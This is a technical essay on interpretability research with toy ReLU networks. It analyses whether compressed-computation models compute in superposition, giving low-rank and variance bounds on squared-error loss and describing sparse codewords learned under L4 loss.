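Semi-non-negative matrix factorization approximates a matrix X by a product UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows and no negative entries. The goal is to minimize the sum of the squared entries of X − UV for a given r. Researchers have used it to cluster data, with the columns of U as cluster centres and the entries of V as degrees of membership. In the trained network, r is the number of neurons, V is W_in and U is W_out.

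Bhagat and colleagues used this method to build a network without training it on the task. They derived its weights from the mixing matrix M alone and set W_in to the non-negative factor. The factorization has to include the identity, because weights that reproduced only M would leave out the ReLU term and do worse than the naive solution.

The resulting network achieved a loss below 0.0833 over a range of σ, and its loss first fell and then rose, roughly as it did for the trained networks. This is good evidence that fitting the mixing matrix is enough to beat the naive score. But the factorized network never reached as low a loss as the trained one, and its weights were less sparse, so it does not fully describe what training finds.

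The higher loss may come from the factorization algorithm. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that finding the best approximate factorization is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The usual methods improve U and V in turn and can stop before reaching the optimum. In one of the paper's tests, on 100 by 200 matrices with r = 80, the average error after 100 rounds from a random start was 5.5 per cent above the best possible. Those matrices were of a different kind, so the figure is only a rough guide. A gap of that size here would raise the loss per feature from about 0.063 to 0.069.

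### Why mixing lowers the loss

The factorization result shows that M can lower the loss, but not why. The following estimate gives a reason. It is not from Bhagat and colleagues, and it assumes one-hot inputs and a non-negative W_in.

An active feature is positive half the time, and its square averages 1/3, so each sign contributes 1/6 of the relevant squared error. After averaging over 100 outputs, the loss per feature is

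L/p = (‖I + M − W_out W_in‖² + ‖M‖²) / 600,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the error on positive inputs, and the second is the mixing that the layer misses on negative inputs.

With 50 neurons, W_out W_in has rank at most 50. If we ignore the sign restriction on W_in for now, the best rank-50 approximation to a symmetric matrix keeps the 50 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Its error is the sum of the squares of the other eigenvalues. On clean labels the target matrix is I, whose eigenvalues are all 1, so no direction is better than any other. Dropping 50 directions gives an error of 50, and the loss per feature is 50/600 = 0.0833, the naive score.

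Mixing makes the eigenvalues unequal. At σ = 0.03, the eigenvalues of a symmetric random matrix of this size lie between about −0.6 and 0.6, so those of I + M lie between about 0.4 and 1.6. The 50 larger ones average about 1.25 and their squares add up to 80, while the 50 smaller ones average about 0.75 and their squares add up to 29. The best 50 directions therefore hold 73 per cent of the target's squared size, compared with exactly half on clean labels. The layer fails to capture 29 of this squared size on positive inputs and another 9 on negative ones, so the loss per feature is 38/600, or 0.063.

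For other values of σ, we can use the known distribution of these eigenvalues, a semicircle that runs from −2s to 2s with s = σ√100 = 10σ. Eigenvalues in its negative half average −8s/(3π), or −0.85s, and their squares average s². The squares of the dropped eigenvalues then add up to 50(1 − 1.70s + s²), and ‖M‖² is 100s². Together they give

L/p ≈ (1/12)(1 − 1.70s + 3s²).

The linear term is the reduction in loss from unequal eigenvalues, and the quadratic term is the increase in loss from mixing that the layer fails to reproduce. The loss is lowest, at about 0.063, when s = 0.28 (σ ≈ 0.028).

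The two-feature example is the smallest case of this calculation. Here I + M has eigenvalue 1 + m for the direction in which the two features are equal, and 1 − m for the direction in which they are opposite. If m is positive, the best one-neuron fit is the shared neuron, which keeps the first direction and puts (1 + m)/2 on both outputs. If m is negative, the second direction has the larger eigenvalue, but a non-negative neuron cannot read it.

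The sign restriction can remove the whole benefit with one neuron, but it hardly matters with 50. Gillis and Kumar prove that requiring one factor to be non-negative raises the rank needed by at most one, so 50 restricted neurons can always fit the matrix at least as well as 49 unrestricted ones. They take the best 49 neurons and add another whose output weights are minus the sum of all the others'. The output weights of the 50 neurons then add up to zero, so for each feature we can raise all 50 input weights equally until none is negative, without changing the outputs. The restriction therefore leads to at most one more dropped eigenvalue, of size about 1, which adds at most about 1/600, or 0.0017, to the loss per feature.

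The estimate also explains why symmetric mixing worked better than fully random mixing. If the entries of M are independent, only the part that M shares with its transpose separates the singular values of I + M to first order, and this part is smaller by a factor of √2. The coefficient 1.70 becomes 1.20, and the gain shrinks accordingly:

| σ | Estimated L/p, symmetric M | Estimated L/p, independent entries |
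|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| 0.03 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 0.06 | 0.088 | 0.113 |

### How well the estimate fits the trained network

The original 1000-dimensional embedding has σ ≈ 0.032. For this σ, the formula for symmetric matrices, which has no fitted constants, gives 0.064. This is close to the value of about 0.06 that Braun and colleagues measured.

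The same calculation predicts the response to a single feature. If we keep the top 50 eigenvectors, the diagonal entries of W_out W_in average 0.5 + 0.42s, or 0.63. This is close to the 0.6 that the neurons added in Braun and colleagues' one-hot test. The network's output is too small because it passes on only part of each feature's direction.

The correlation with M also follows. For the original embedding, the off-diagonal entries of W_out W_in should be about 1.8 times those of M, with a correlation of about 0.9. The network exaggerates the mixing because its neurons favour directions in which M is positive, so even the part of the identity that they pass on has an off-diagonal pattern resembling M. The false values from sharing neurons therefore tend to fall where the targets already have mixing terms of the same sign.

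The measured loss is slightly below the estimate, probably because the estimate assumes that W_in has no negative entries, whereas the trained W_in is only mostly non-negative. A neuron with a negative weight on some feature fires when that feature is negative, and can then supply some of the mixing terms that a strictly non-negative layer misses. If the entries of W_in can have any sign, a similar argument gives a lower bound on the loss of any 50-neuron layer on one-hot inputs. For symmetric M, the bound is (1/12)(1 − 1.70s + 2s²), or about 0.055 for the original embedding, though it may not be achievable. The measured 0.06 lies between this bound and the estimate for non-negative weights. Without mixing, the bound and the estimate are both 0.0833.

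The best σ is less certain. Bhagat and colleagues found the lowest loss around σ = 0.03, which agrees with the estimate of 0.028 for symmetric matrices. However, they describe the entries in that experiment as random draws from a normal distribution. If the entries were independent, the estimated minimum would be at σ = 0.02. Negative input weights would move it to a larger σ because they reduce the loss that mixing adds, but we should not read much into the agreement with 0.028.

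The weakest assumption is that inputs are one-hot. At p = 0.01, when one feature is active, at least one other is also active about 63 per cent of the time. But the assumption has experimental support, because Bhagat and colleagues found that networks they trained on inputs with exactly one active feature behaved very similarly to networks trained at p = 0.01 or below.

### Sparse and dense inputs

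The calculation concerns only the sparse solution, which training finds at p up to about 0.05. This solution's loss per feature rises as more features become active, because the same neurons then receive both positive and negative signals.

When p is about 0.2 or higher, training finds the dense solution, which has one neuron for each of about half the features and gives the rest a near-constant output. On one-hot inputs, the network produces nearly 100 per cent of the correct response for features with their own neurons and barely responds to the others. Its loss per feature stays constant on inputs sparser than those it was trained on. The loss falls on dense inputs because the near-constant output then acts as a bias, a trainable constant that many networks add to each output but this one lacks.

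Bhagat and colleagues call their hand-built version of this network "naive + offset". For the 50 features without neurons, it sets all the output weights to the same small positive number, which they tuned separately for each p. This version did at least as well as the trained networks on dense inputs with clean labels, so the explanation of the dense solution seems essentially complete.

At p = 0.2, the values of the 50 neurons add up to 2.5 on average. The best output weight is about 0.016, which produces an average offset of 0.04. This is a little below the ideal constant of p/4, or 0.05, because the sum of the neurons' values still fluctuates. The offset lowers the loss per feature from 0.0833 to about 0.078. At p = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.069. At p = 0.1 the gain is 0.002, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.00005. The offset always helps, but on sparse inputs the improvement is too small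 to notice. The dense solution beats the naive score without computing more ReLU functions than it has neurons, since a constant is not a ReLU function of the ignored feature.

The switch from one solution to the other happens somewhere between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2. Bhagat and colleagues did not establish what determines it, and they tested the hand-built dense network only on clean labels. They thought the behaviour was much the same with mixing but did not investigate this.

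### What the low-rank account leaves unexplained

The calculation's main gap is that it doesn't explain why the trained weights are sparse. When W_in is non-negative, the output on one-hot inputs depends only on the product W_out W_in. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and the calculation gives no reason for training to prefer a pair with a few large entries. The exact constructions of Gillis and Kumar tend to be dense instead, with almost every entry of the non-negative factor above zero.

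The trained network may learn sparse weights because some inputs have several active features. Suppose every neuron has input weights close to 1 for features 1 and 2, and that x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.5. Every neuron then receives about 0.3 and fires, so the layer passes on both features, although the ReLU of the second should be zero. If instead x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.8, no neuron fires, and the layer loses the positive feature as well. When each neuron has large input weights for only a few features, the neurons for feature 1 can be on while those for feature 2 are off. Sparse weights would therefore do better when two or more features are active, which may also partly explain why the trained network outperforms the factorized one.

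Training networks on strictly one-hot inputs would test this explanation. Two features would never activate the same neuron at once, so training would have no such reason to make W_in sparse. If the weights were still equally sparse, the preference for sparsity would have to come from something else, such as the random starting weights or the way gradient descent approaches a solution. Bhagat and colleagues report similar behaviour in the one-hot case, but that does not settle the question, because networks with very different weights can respond to single features in the same way.

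## Why squared error does not reward shared neurons

A short proof shows what the experiments on clean labels could not: with 50 neurons, no choice of weights can bring the loss more than slightly below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. The small difference comes from reproducing the average of the targets. Sharing neurons can't lower the mean squared error on this task, so training to minimize it does not favor shared neurons.

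Linda and Phil presented much of this argument in a July 2026 forum post, *MSE loss does not generate superposition* (MSE is mean squared error). They acknowledge that others had already seen the effect. Linda had seen it in a different experiment, in which a network had to represent more small circuits than it had hidden neurons, with only one or a few circuits running at a time. Linda added noise to the inputs. Using fewer neurons per circuit lets less noise through, but using more makes the circuits easier to tell apart, so Linda expected the network to settle on an intermediate number. Instead, it used close to the smallest possible number of neurons for each circuit.

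### Four losses on very small networks

Linda and Phil consider only the last step of a network, in which D neurons produce a larger number of outputs, T. Each feature is either 0 or 1, exactly z of them are 1 at a time, and every such combination is equally likely. The outputs should copy the features. The neurons' values may depend on the features in any way, as if many earlier layers had computed them, but each output must be a weighted sum of those values.

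Copying requires no computation, but it can still be used to find the lowest possible loss, because a network that has to compute its targets cannot do better than one that receives them as inputs.

They trained linear networks, with no ReLU and no added constants, that squeeze the features into two neurons and read them out again. They tried three, four and five features with one active at a time, and five features with two active. In each case they trained five networks with each of four losses: L², L⁴, binary cross-entropy and ordinary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy scores each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Ordinary cross-entropy scores all the outputs together as a choice of one feature, so it only makes sense when exactly one is active.

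With two neurons, each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. In superposition, no arrow should be close to another arrow or to its opposite. With one active feature, squared error was the only loss that produced no clear pattern, and two features often had almost the same arrow. The L⁴ loss kept the arrows separated in both ways, and cross-entropy arguably gave the clearest superposition. Binary cross-entropy worked for three features, but with four or five it represented two at roughly right angles and the rest hardly at all. With two of five features active, none of the losses produced a clear pattern. These results come from a few runs of very small networks, and Linda and Phil put more weight on their calculations.

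### Different encodings with the same loss

They compare three ways of encoding T features in D neurons. The formulas are simplest when one feature is active at a time.

The naive solution gives D features a neuron each and ignores the other T − D. It makes an error of 1 on one output whenever an ignored feature is active, so its mean squared error over all outputs is

(T − D)/T².

Alternatively, each neuron can serve T/D features and send s times its value to each of their outputs. The active feature's output is then too low by 1 − s, and the outputs of the other features in its group are too high by s. The loss is smallest at s = D/T, where it is again (T − D)/T².

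In the third encoding, each feature gets a random direction of length 1 in the space of the neurons' values. Each output measures how far those values extend along its own feature's direction and multiplies the result by s. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/D, and with the best s the loss is

(T − 1)/(T(T + D − 1)).

For 100 features and 50 neurons, this is 0.0066, compared with 0.0050 for the other two encodings. Random directions, the usual picture of superposition, therefore give about a third more error than ignoring half the features.

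Random directions are not the best possible arrangement, though. For three features and two neurons, Linda and Phil use the corners of an equilateral triangle, where any two directions have an inner product of −½. If feature 1 is active, the outputs are s, −s/2 and −s/2, and the total squared error is

(1 − s)² + s²/2.

This is smallest at s = 2/3, where the outputs are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. All three errors have size 1/3, so the mean squared error is 1/9. The naive solution handles two features perfectly and misses the third completely, so its mean squared error is also 1/9. A shared neuron gives the same result:

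| Encoding of three features in two neurons | Total squared error when feature 1, 2 or 3 is active | Mean squared error | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 have a neuron each, 3 has none | 0, 0, 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1 has its own neuron, 2 and 3 share one | 0, ½, ½ | 1/9 | ½ |
| Triangle | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1/9 | ⅓ |

Linda and Phil found the same tie for four features in three neurons, where a regular tetrahedron and the naive solution both score 1/16. They suspected that all encodings tie when one feature is active, provided the network uses all its neurons and has the best possible read-out. Their only candidate for a general proof came from the language model Opus, and they had not checked it closely enough to trust it.

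### A proof for 100 features and 50 neurons

The following proof starts from the three-feature case and is not from their post or the papers on compressed computation. With two neurons, all outputs lie in a plane through zero, so they have no component perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle in this way, as what remains of three perpendicular directions after removing the direction (1, 1, 1). The naive solution removes (0, 0, 1), and the encoding in which features 2 and 3 share a neuron removes (0, 1, −1).

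If we scale the removed direction to length 1, the squares of its three coordinates are the three total errors in the table. For the triangle, each coordinate is 1/√3 and each error is 1/3. The squared coordinates of any direction of length 1 add up to 1, so choosing a different plane moves error between features without changing their sum.

The same argument works for 50 neurons and 100 features. The output W_out h is a weighted sum of the 50 columns of W_out, so whatever the hidden layer computes, the output lies in a subspace with at most 50 dimensions. That leaves at least 50 perpendicular directions along which the output is always zero. Call 50 of them q₁ to q₅₀, each of length 1. If the target is 1 for feature i and 0 for all others, the squared error is at least the sum of the squares of the i-th coordinates of q₁ to q₅₀. Summed over all 100 features, this minimum equals the total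 squared length of the 50 directions, which is 50 whichever subspace the network uses.

In the compressed-computation task, the target of an active feature is ReLU(x), whose square averages 1/6, so the loss per feature on one-hot inputs is at least 50/600, or 0.0833. The previous section derived the same figure for clean labels by assuming non-negative input weights, but this proof holds for any input weights.

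When several features are active, we can use the variance of the targets. For independent features, each target has a mean of p/4 and a mean square of p/6, so its variance is p/6 − p²/16. Because the targets are independent and equally variable, they have this same variance along every direction of length 1, including the 50 that the network can't reach. The total squared error is therefore at least 50(p/6 − p²/16). Dividing by the 100 outputs and by p gives

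L/p ≥ 1/12 − p/32.

The limit is 0.0830 at p = 0.01 and 0.0802 at p = 0.1. A network can go below 1/12 only if its outputs can reproduce the average target, which is p/4 on every output. The offset network does this on dense inputs without needing to share neurons between ReLU functions. Trainable constants on the outputs would not lower the limit, because they can change only the average of the errors, not their variance. Adding layers before the last 50 neurons would not lower it either.

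For purely linear networks, this is a special case of the well-known result that the best linear compression keeps the data's principal components, the directions in which it varies most. Elhage and colleagues gave their features different importances, so their linear model always kept the most important ones. If all features are equally important and independent, no direction is better than another, which fits the irregular arrows that Linda and Phil found.

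Their case with two of five features active is an exception. The targets always add up to 2, so the best encodings use one dimension for this constant average and have only one left for telling the features apart. They were right to doubt that all encodings perform equally well when more than one feature is active.

### Why random directions score worse

If all full-rank encodings tie on one-hot inputs, it is odd that random directions came out a third worse. Linda and Phil think the cause is that they used the same strength s for every feature, when a feature with close neighbours should have a lower strength than an isolated one. We can check this with a quantity from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If w_i is the direction of feature i, its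 capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, two features on the same neuron have ½ each, and the corners of the triangle have ⅔ each. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

Suppose each output reads along its own feature's direction, with the best strength for that feature. Its squared error, summed over all T one-hot inputs, is then exactly 1 − C_i, so the total error is T minus the sum of the capacities. For 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, the capacities sum to only about 34, which leaves a total error of about 66. Using a single strength for all features gives almost the same error, so tuning the strengths separately helps very little.

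The main problem is that each output reads only along its own direction. If the read-out weights are free, each output can also subtract part of the interference from neighbouring features, and the total error falls to 50 with the directions unchanged. So the random encoding can match the others, but only with a better read-out.

### A tie that the ReLU breaks

The proof gives a lower limit on the loss. A network with shared neurons usually has a higher loss than this limit, because active features of opposite sign partly cancel in a shared neuron. When several features are active, the naive solution's loss is still 0.0833, whereas a shared encoding has cancellation errors in addition to the error it can't avoid.

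The naive solution therefore has a slightly lower squared error than one that shares neurons in the compressed-computation network, although the two errors are equal in a linear network. This matches the results of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose plain layer consistently learned the naive solution when they trained it with squared error on clean labels at p = 0.02.

Linda and Phil caution that a network trained with squared error may still end up with something like superposition because of its random starting weights, and they mention the original compressed-computation model as an example. But the mixing term explains that model better. The mixing term makes the choice of subspace matter again, and random starting weights would not lead the neurons to the directions that M favours.

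### What the test with clean labels can show

Bhagat and colleagues are wrong to infer that a network trained with M = 0 should also beat the naive loss if the original network owed its good loss to computation in superposition. At p = 0.01, the best imaginable network with 50 neurons would score 0.0830, which is too close to the naive loss of 0.0833 to notice on a plot, and the difference would come from an offset. No shared encoding could have passed this test, however well it computed the 100 functions.

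No network with 50 neurons can score 0.06 on clean labels at p = 0.01, so the advantage in the original score came from the mixing term. The proof requires no training runs, and it covers any weights that gradient descent might have failed to find.

The test can't distinguish a network that shares neurons from one that doesn't, because both fail it. The experiment of moving a trained network to clean labels has the same limitation. It rules out a shared method that scores 0.06 on clean labels, but no network can reach that score, so the loss could not have fallen back towards 0.06 whatever the network had learned before the switch. The weights after the switch would have been more informative than the loss, since they could have shown whether each neuron had come to serve a single feature.

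The case against the original model now has less evidence behind it, but the model's trained weights and the network built from M alone still support it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim claim that, without the mixing term, any substantial improvement over the naive solution must come from superposition. The proof rules out a substantial improvement under squared error, so their claim is useful only with another loss. The same limit applies to their network trained on the fourth power of the error, so its mean squared error per feature, taken over all inputs and outputs, can't be below 0.0827 at p = 0.02.

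### Output ReLUs and summed outputs

The proof applies only if the outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' values, with at most a constant added. In the 2022 storage model of Elhage and colleagues, each weighted sum also goes through a ReLU, so the outputs can leave the subspace. In the triangle, with s = 1 and feature 1 active, the sums are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. These outputs are exactly right, while the naive solution still has a loss of 1/9. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of the ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative constant added before the ReLU can also remove small positive interference.

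In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of storage model with squared error on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. At this scale too, the network represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tested. Narrow networks left some features out entirely, even though all were equally important. Networks above a critical width represented every feature. This width grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active.

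For a width of 1,000, the approximate formula of Guo and colleagues gives a mean squared error of about 0.0009. The variance argument shows that a linear read-out cannot get below about 0.0060 on the same task. Linda and Phil's opening statement that squared error is unusually bad for any type of toy model of superposition is therefore too broad, although their calculations are correct for linear read-outs.

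The compressed-computation network can't use this solution. If each of its 100 outputs had a ReLU, the output units could compute all 100 functions themselves, and the hidden layer would only have to store the inputs.

Squared error can also favour shared neurons when the read-out is linear, if the network has only one output. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, each neuron squares its input, and the network has to output a single number, the weighted sum of the squares of all features. Suppose that two equally important features have one neuron between them. If the neuron reads both, it computes

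(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

The error is 2x₁x₂, which is zero unless both features are active. The network doesn't have to identify which feature produced the value, and it has no idle output that could receive a false value.

We applied their loss formula to features with the same distribution as in the compressed-computation task, but rescaled to have variance 1. At p = 0.01, the expected squared error is about 4 if the neuron reads both features and 179 if it reads only one. Sharing gives a lower error for all p below 0.6. Sharing doesn't have this advantage in the compressed-computation task, because that task has a separate output for each function, and every output has to be close to zero when its feature is inactive.

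### Bushnaq's suggestions for a better task

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original compressed-computation paper, had expected this kind of difficulty. In a comment on the 2025 post by Bhagat and colleagues, he wrote that training in such a setup was unlikely to produce computation in superposition, because computation in superposition is mainly about limiting the worst-case noise. It does many things at once, all imprecisely, and squared error on many continuous labels is a bad way to score that. He thought researchers needed more discrete labels, a loss that punishes outlier errors more, or a computation with several steps in which later steps depend on many imprecise intermediate results.

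The triangle illustrates his point about worst-case noise. All three encodings in the table have the same mean squared error, but the largest error is 1 for the naive solution and only ⅓ for the triangle. Elhage and colleagues similarly noted that their linear model penalizes the sum of the squared overlaps between features, whereas the largest overlap is what matters in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Spreading interference evenly over many features can make the largest overlap small even when the sum of squares can't fall any further.

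Discrete labels would help only if the scoring were discrete too. Linda and Phil's targets are all 0 or 1, yet the triangle and the naive solution still tie under squared error. If an output counts as correct when it is on the right side of ½, the triangle's outputs of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 are all correct, while the naive solution still fails on the feature it ignores.

A computation with several steps could help for a similar reason. The proof applies only to the final outputs, and a ReLU in a later layer can remove small false values from intermediate results, as the output ReLU does in the storage model. Adding layers before the same 100 linear outputs would not be enough, because the loss would still measure the squared error of each output.

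Changing the loss is the simplest of his suggestions, since the network and its task can stay the same. In the three-feature example, the mean fourth power of the error is 1/9 for the naive solution and 1/81 for the triangle. The two solutions no longer tie, and the triangle, which treats all features equally, has one-ninth the loss. Bushnaq's comment gave Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim the idea of training the 100-feature network this way.

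## The same network trained on the fourth power of the error

Without the residual connection, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network learned the naive solution under squared error. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it responded to all 100 features in almost the same way.

The main version of the model has no embedding either, so its 50 neurons take the 100 features directly as input. The neurons have no trainable constants. Each feature is active with probability p = 0.02, so when one feature is active, about two others are active too, on average. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 8,192 inputs each, using Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

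### Equal errors and a low L⁴ loss

Under L⁴ loss, an error of 0.5 counts 625 times as much as an error of 0.1, compared with 25 times under squared error. A network that ignores a feature makes an error as large as the feature's value whenever that value is positive. L⁴ loss therefore heavily penalizes ignoring any feature completely.

To find out whether a network ignores features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated the mean squared error for each of the 100 features and divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 if all features have the same error. It is 1 for the naive solution, where half of the errors are zero and the other half are equal. The network trained with L² loss had a ratio of 0.999, and the one trained with L⁴ loss had 0.031. They also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8. All the exponents above 2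 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, which varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts. The low ratio therefore doesn't depend on the exponent being 4. An exponent of 2 gives a different result because it is the only one for which so many ways of dividing up the error have the same loss.

A network that always outputs zero would also have equal errors, so the loss matters too. The naive solution's L⁴ loss is about 28 times that of the trained network. A version that adds a small offset to the 50 ignored outputs, like the hand-built network of Bhagat and colleagues, has about 26 times the trained loss. The offset helps so little because the layer has to produce it using neurons that are mostly inactive on sparse inputs. We estimate that a trainable constant on each ignored output would lower the naive loss by about 37 per cent, to about 18 times the trained loss. A random network has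 about 56 times the trained loss, which is no better than always outputting zero, since that misses twice as many features as the naive solution and so has twice its loss.

But a network can beat the naive L⁴ loss without telling its features apart. If each neuron serves two features and sends half its value to each of their outputs, an active feature with value 1 causes two errors of ½, whose fourth powers add up to 1/8. The naive solution causes an error of 1 for half the features and none for the rest, which averages ½. On one-hot inputs, pairing therefore cuts the naive loss to a quarter, even though the two outputs are equal whichever feature of the pair is active. The trained network's loss is lower still by a factor of roughly seven, which pairing can't explain.

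### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The entries of the trained W_in fall into two separate groups. About 11 per cent are large and positive, with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.06. The rest are small and negative, with mean −0.02 and standard deviation 0.01. The neurons with large entries for a feature form its codeword. They fire when the feature is positive, while the other neurons receive a slightly negative input and stay silent.

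Each codeword has five to seven neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The network in Gibson's concurrent study also learned binary codes, on a different task.

When codewords overlap only slightly, the network can apply the ReLU almost separately to each feature, even when several are active. As a simplified example, suppose every codeword has five neurons, all input weights are 1, and each output averages the neurons in its codeword. Features 1 and 2 share one neuron, and their values are 0.8 and −0.5. The shared neuron has the value 0.3 and feature 1's other four have 0.8, so output 1 is 0.7. Feature 2's other four neurons receive −0.5, which the ReLU sets to 0, so output 2 is 0.06. The correct outputs are 0.8 and 0. If the two features shared all five neurons, both outputs would be 0.3.

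The number of neuron pairs may explain why the codewords have about this length. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and if no two codewords share more than one neuron, each pair can occur in only one codeword. A hundred codewords of five neurons use 1,000 pairs, but a hundred codewords of six would use 1,500, so some would have to share two neurons. Shorter codewords avoid this problem, but each shared neuron then makes up a larger part of the codeword and causes more interference. A length between five and six is a reasonable compromise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not give this explanation, but the best hand-designed code in their tests had codewords of five neurons.

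The output weights are almost proportional to W_in⁺, the pseudoinverse of the input weights W_in, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two matrices. Multiplying the neurons' values by the pseudoinverse gives the shortest input vector that would produce those values if there were no ReLU. Because the codewords overlap so little, the pseudoinverse is also close to a scaled transpose of W_in, so each output mostly adds up the neurons in its own feature's codeword.

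In the codeword swap test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values that one feature produces and placed them on the codeword of another. For every pair of features with equally long codewords, the largest output belonged to the feature whose codeword they had used. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, whatever their exact values. However, the test is easy to pass because the values are all similar, and the output for the chosen codeword receives all of them, while other outputs receive only those on shared neurons. A naive network would also pass for the 50 features that have their own neurons. The test also covers only one active feature at a time, and it checks which output is largest but not whether its value is right.

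Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see their network as an instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, though they call the match suggestive rather than exact. Shi and colleagues think that only the general pattern matches, and that the trained network lacks the hand-built network's guarantee of a small error on every permitted input.

The shared neurons also work differently in the two networks. In the hand-built layer, as Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron receives a random subset of true-or-false inputs and has a constant of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are true. A neuron that receives two features can therefore help compute their AND. In the trained network, one active feature is enough to make a neuron fire, and no target depends on a combination of features. Sharing therefore saves neurons but otherwise only causes interference.

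### A description with three numbers

Let C be the codeword matrix, with a row for each feature, a column for each neuron, and an entry of 1 wherever the neuron belongs to the feature's codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim approximate the whole network by

W_in = a Cᵀ + b (1 − Cᵀ),  W_out = c W_in⁺,

where 1 stands for a matrix of ones. The description has three adjustable numbers: the input weight a inside a codeword, the input weight b outside it, and the scale c of the output weights. With the trained network's own codewords and the best values of a, b and c, the L⁴ loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. The description still needs the 5,000 yes-or-no entries of C, so they also tested how much the particular codewords matter.

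For this test they generated new codewords in two ways. The random codes fixed only the length of the codewords, while the biregular codes also gave every neuron the same number of codewords. They then reduced the overlaps in each code over 800,000 steps. In each step they picked two feature–neuron assignments and swapped the neurons, unless this increased the sum of the squared overlaps.

| Input weights | Output weights | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
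|---|---|---|
| Random code, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Biregular code, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random code with reduced overlaps, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Biregular code with reduced overlaps, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | Trained freely | 1.06 |
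| Trained codewords, every entry fitted | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Original trained weights | Pseudoinverse, swapped in afterwards | 1.15 |
| Trained from scratch with the pseudoinverse | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |

The designed codes in the table all have codewords of five neurons. The best of them slightly outperforms the trained codewords under the same three-number description, so training doesn't seem to have found a special set. Even the worst has a loss of only 1.9, compared with 28 for the naive solution. Any reasonable sparse code accounts for most of the improvement, so the good fit is strong evidence for the general mechanism but provides little evidence about the details.

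Some of those details remain unexplained. No three-number network comes within 10 per cent of the trained loss, and making all the large input weights equal raises the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that neurons in more codewords have smaller weights. The correlation is about −0.82, which accounts for about 67 per cent of the variance. A natural interpretation is that the network reduces the weights of overloaded neurons.

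But fitting every entry in a biregular code, where all neurons have the same load, still gave weights with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, compared with 0.17 in the trained network. If differences in load caused two-thirds of the variance, removing them should have reduced the coefficient to about 0.10. Load is probably only part of the reason the weights vary, or it is correlated with something else that affects them.

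The output weights are easier to explain. Replacing them with the pseudoinverse after training raises the loss by 15 per cent, but using the pseudoinverse from the start of training raises it by only 5 per cent. Most of the 15 per cent therefore comes from replacing output weights that training had adjusted to match the input weights.

### The errors on inactive outputs

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network with more features than neurons must share neurons to achieve a low error on all features. They compare the networks by each feature's mean squared error on inputs where that feature is positive. By this measure, the L⁴ network is far better than the naive solution.

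This comparison apparently doesn't count false values on the outputs of inactive features, which make up most of the interference. In the published plot, a network that always outputs zero scores 1/3, the mean square of a positive feature. It would get exactly this score if the comparison counted only a feature's own output on inputs where that feature is positive.

We can calculate how large these false values must be. If only feature j is active, with a positive value v, the output is v times a fixed column of numbers, because the layer has no constants. Placing the columns for all 100 features side by side gives a matrix R, and a perfect network would have R = I. The diagonal entries of R are the slopes of each feature's response to its own input. These slopes average 0.81 in the trained network, so they add up to 81.

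With 50 neurons, R has rank at most 50. For such a matrix, the sum of the squared entries, ‖R‖², is at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by 50. This is a standard inequality, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof. Here it means that ‖R‖² ≥ 81²/50 = 131.2, so the total squared error is

‖I − R‖² = 100 − 2 × 81 + ‖R‖² ≥ 69.2.

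The ReLU of an active feature has a mean square of 1/6. Multiplying by 1/6 and dividing by the 100 outputs gives a loss per feature of at least 0.115 on one-hot inputs, compared with 0.0833 for the naive solution. Errors on negative inputs would only increase the 0.115.

If all the slopes are 0.81, the errors divide up as follows when one feature is active with value 1:

| | Naive solution | L⁴ network |
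|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the feature's own output | 0 or 1, average 0.5 | 0.036 |
| Sum of squared errors on the other 99 outputs | 0 | at least 0.656 |
| Total squared error | average 0.5 | at least 0.692 |
| Loss per feature (L/p) on one-hot inputs | 0.0833 | at least 0.115 |

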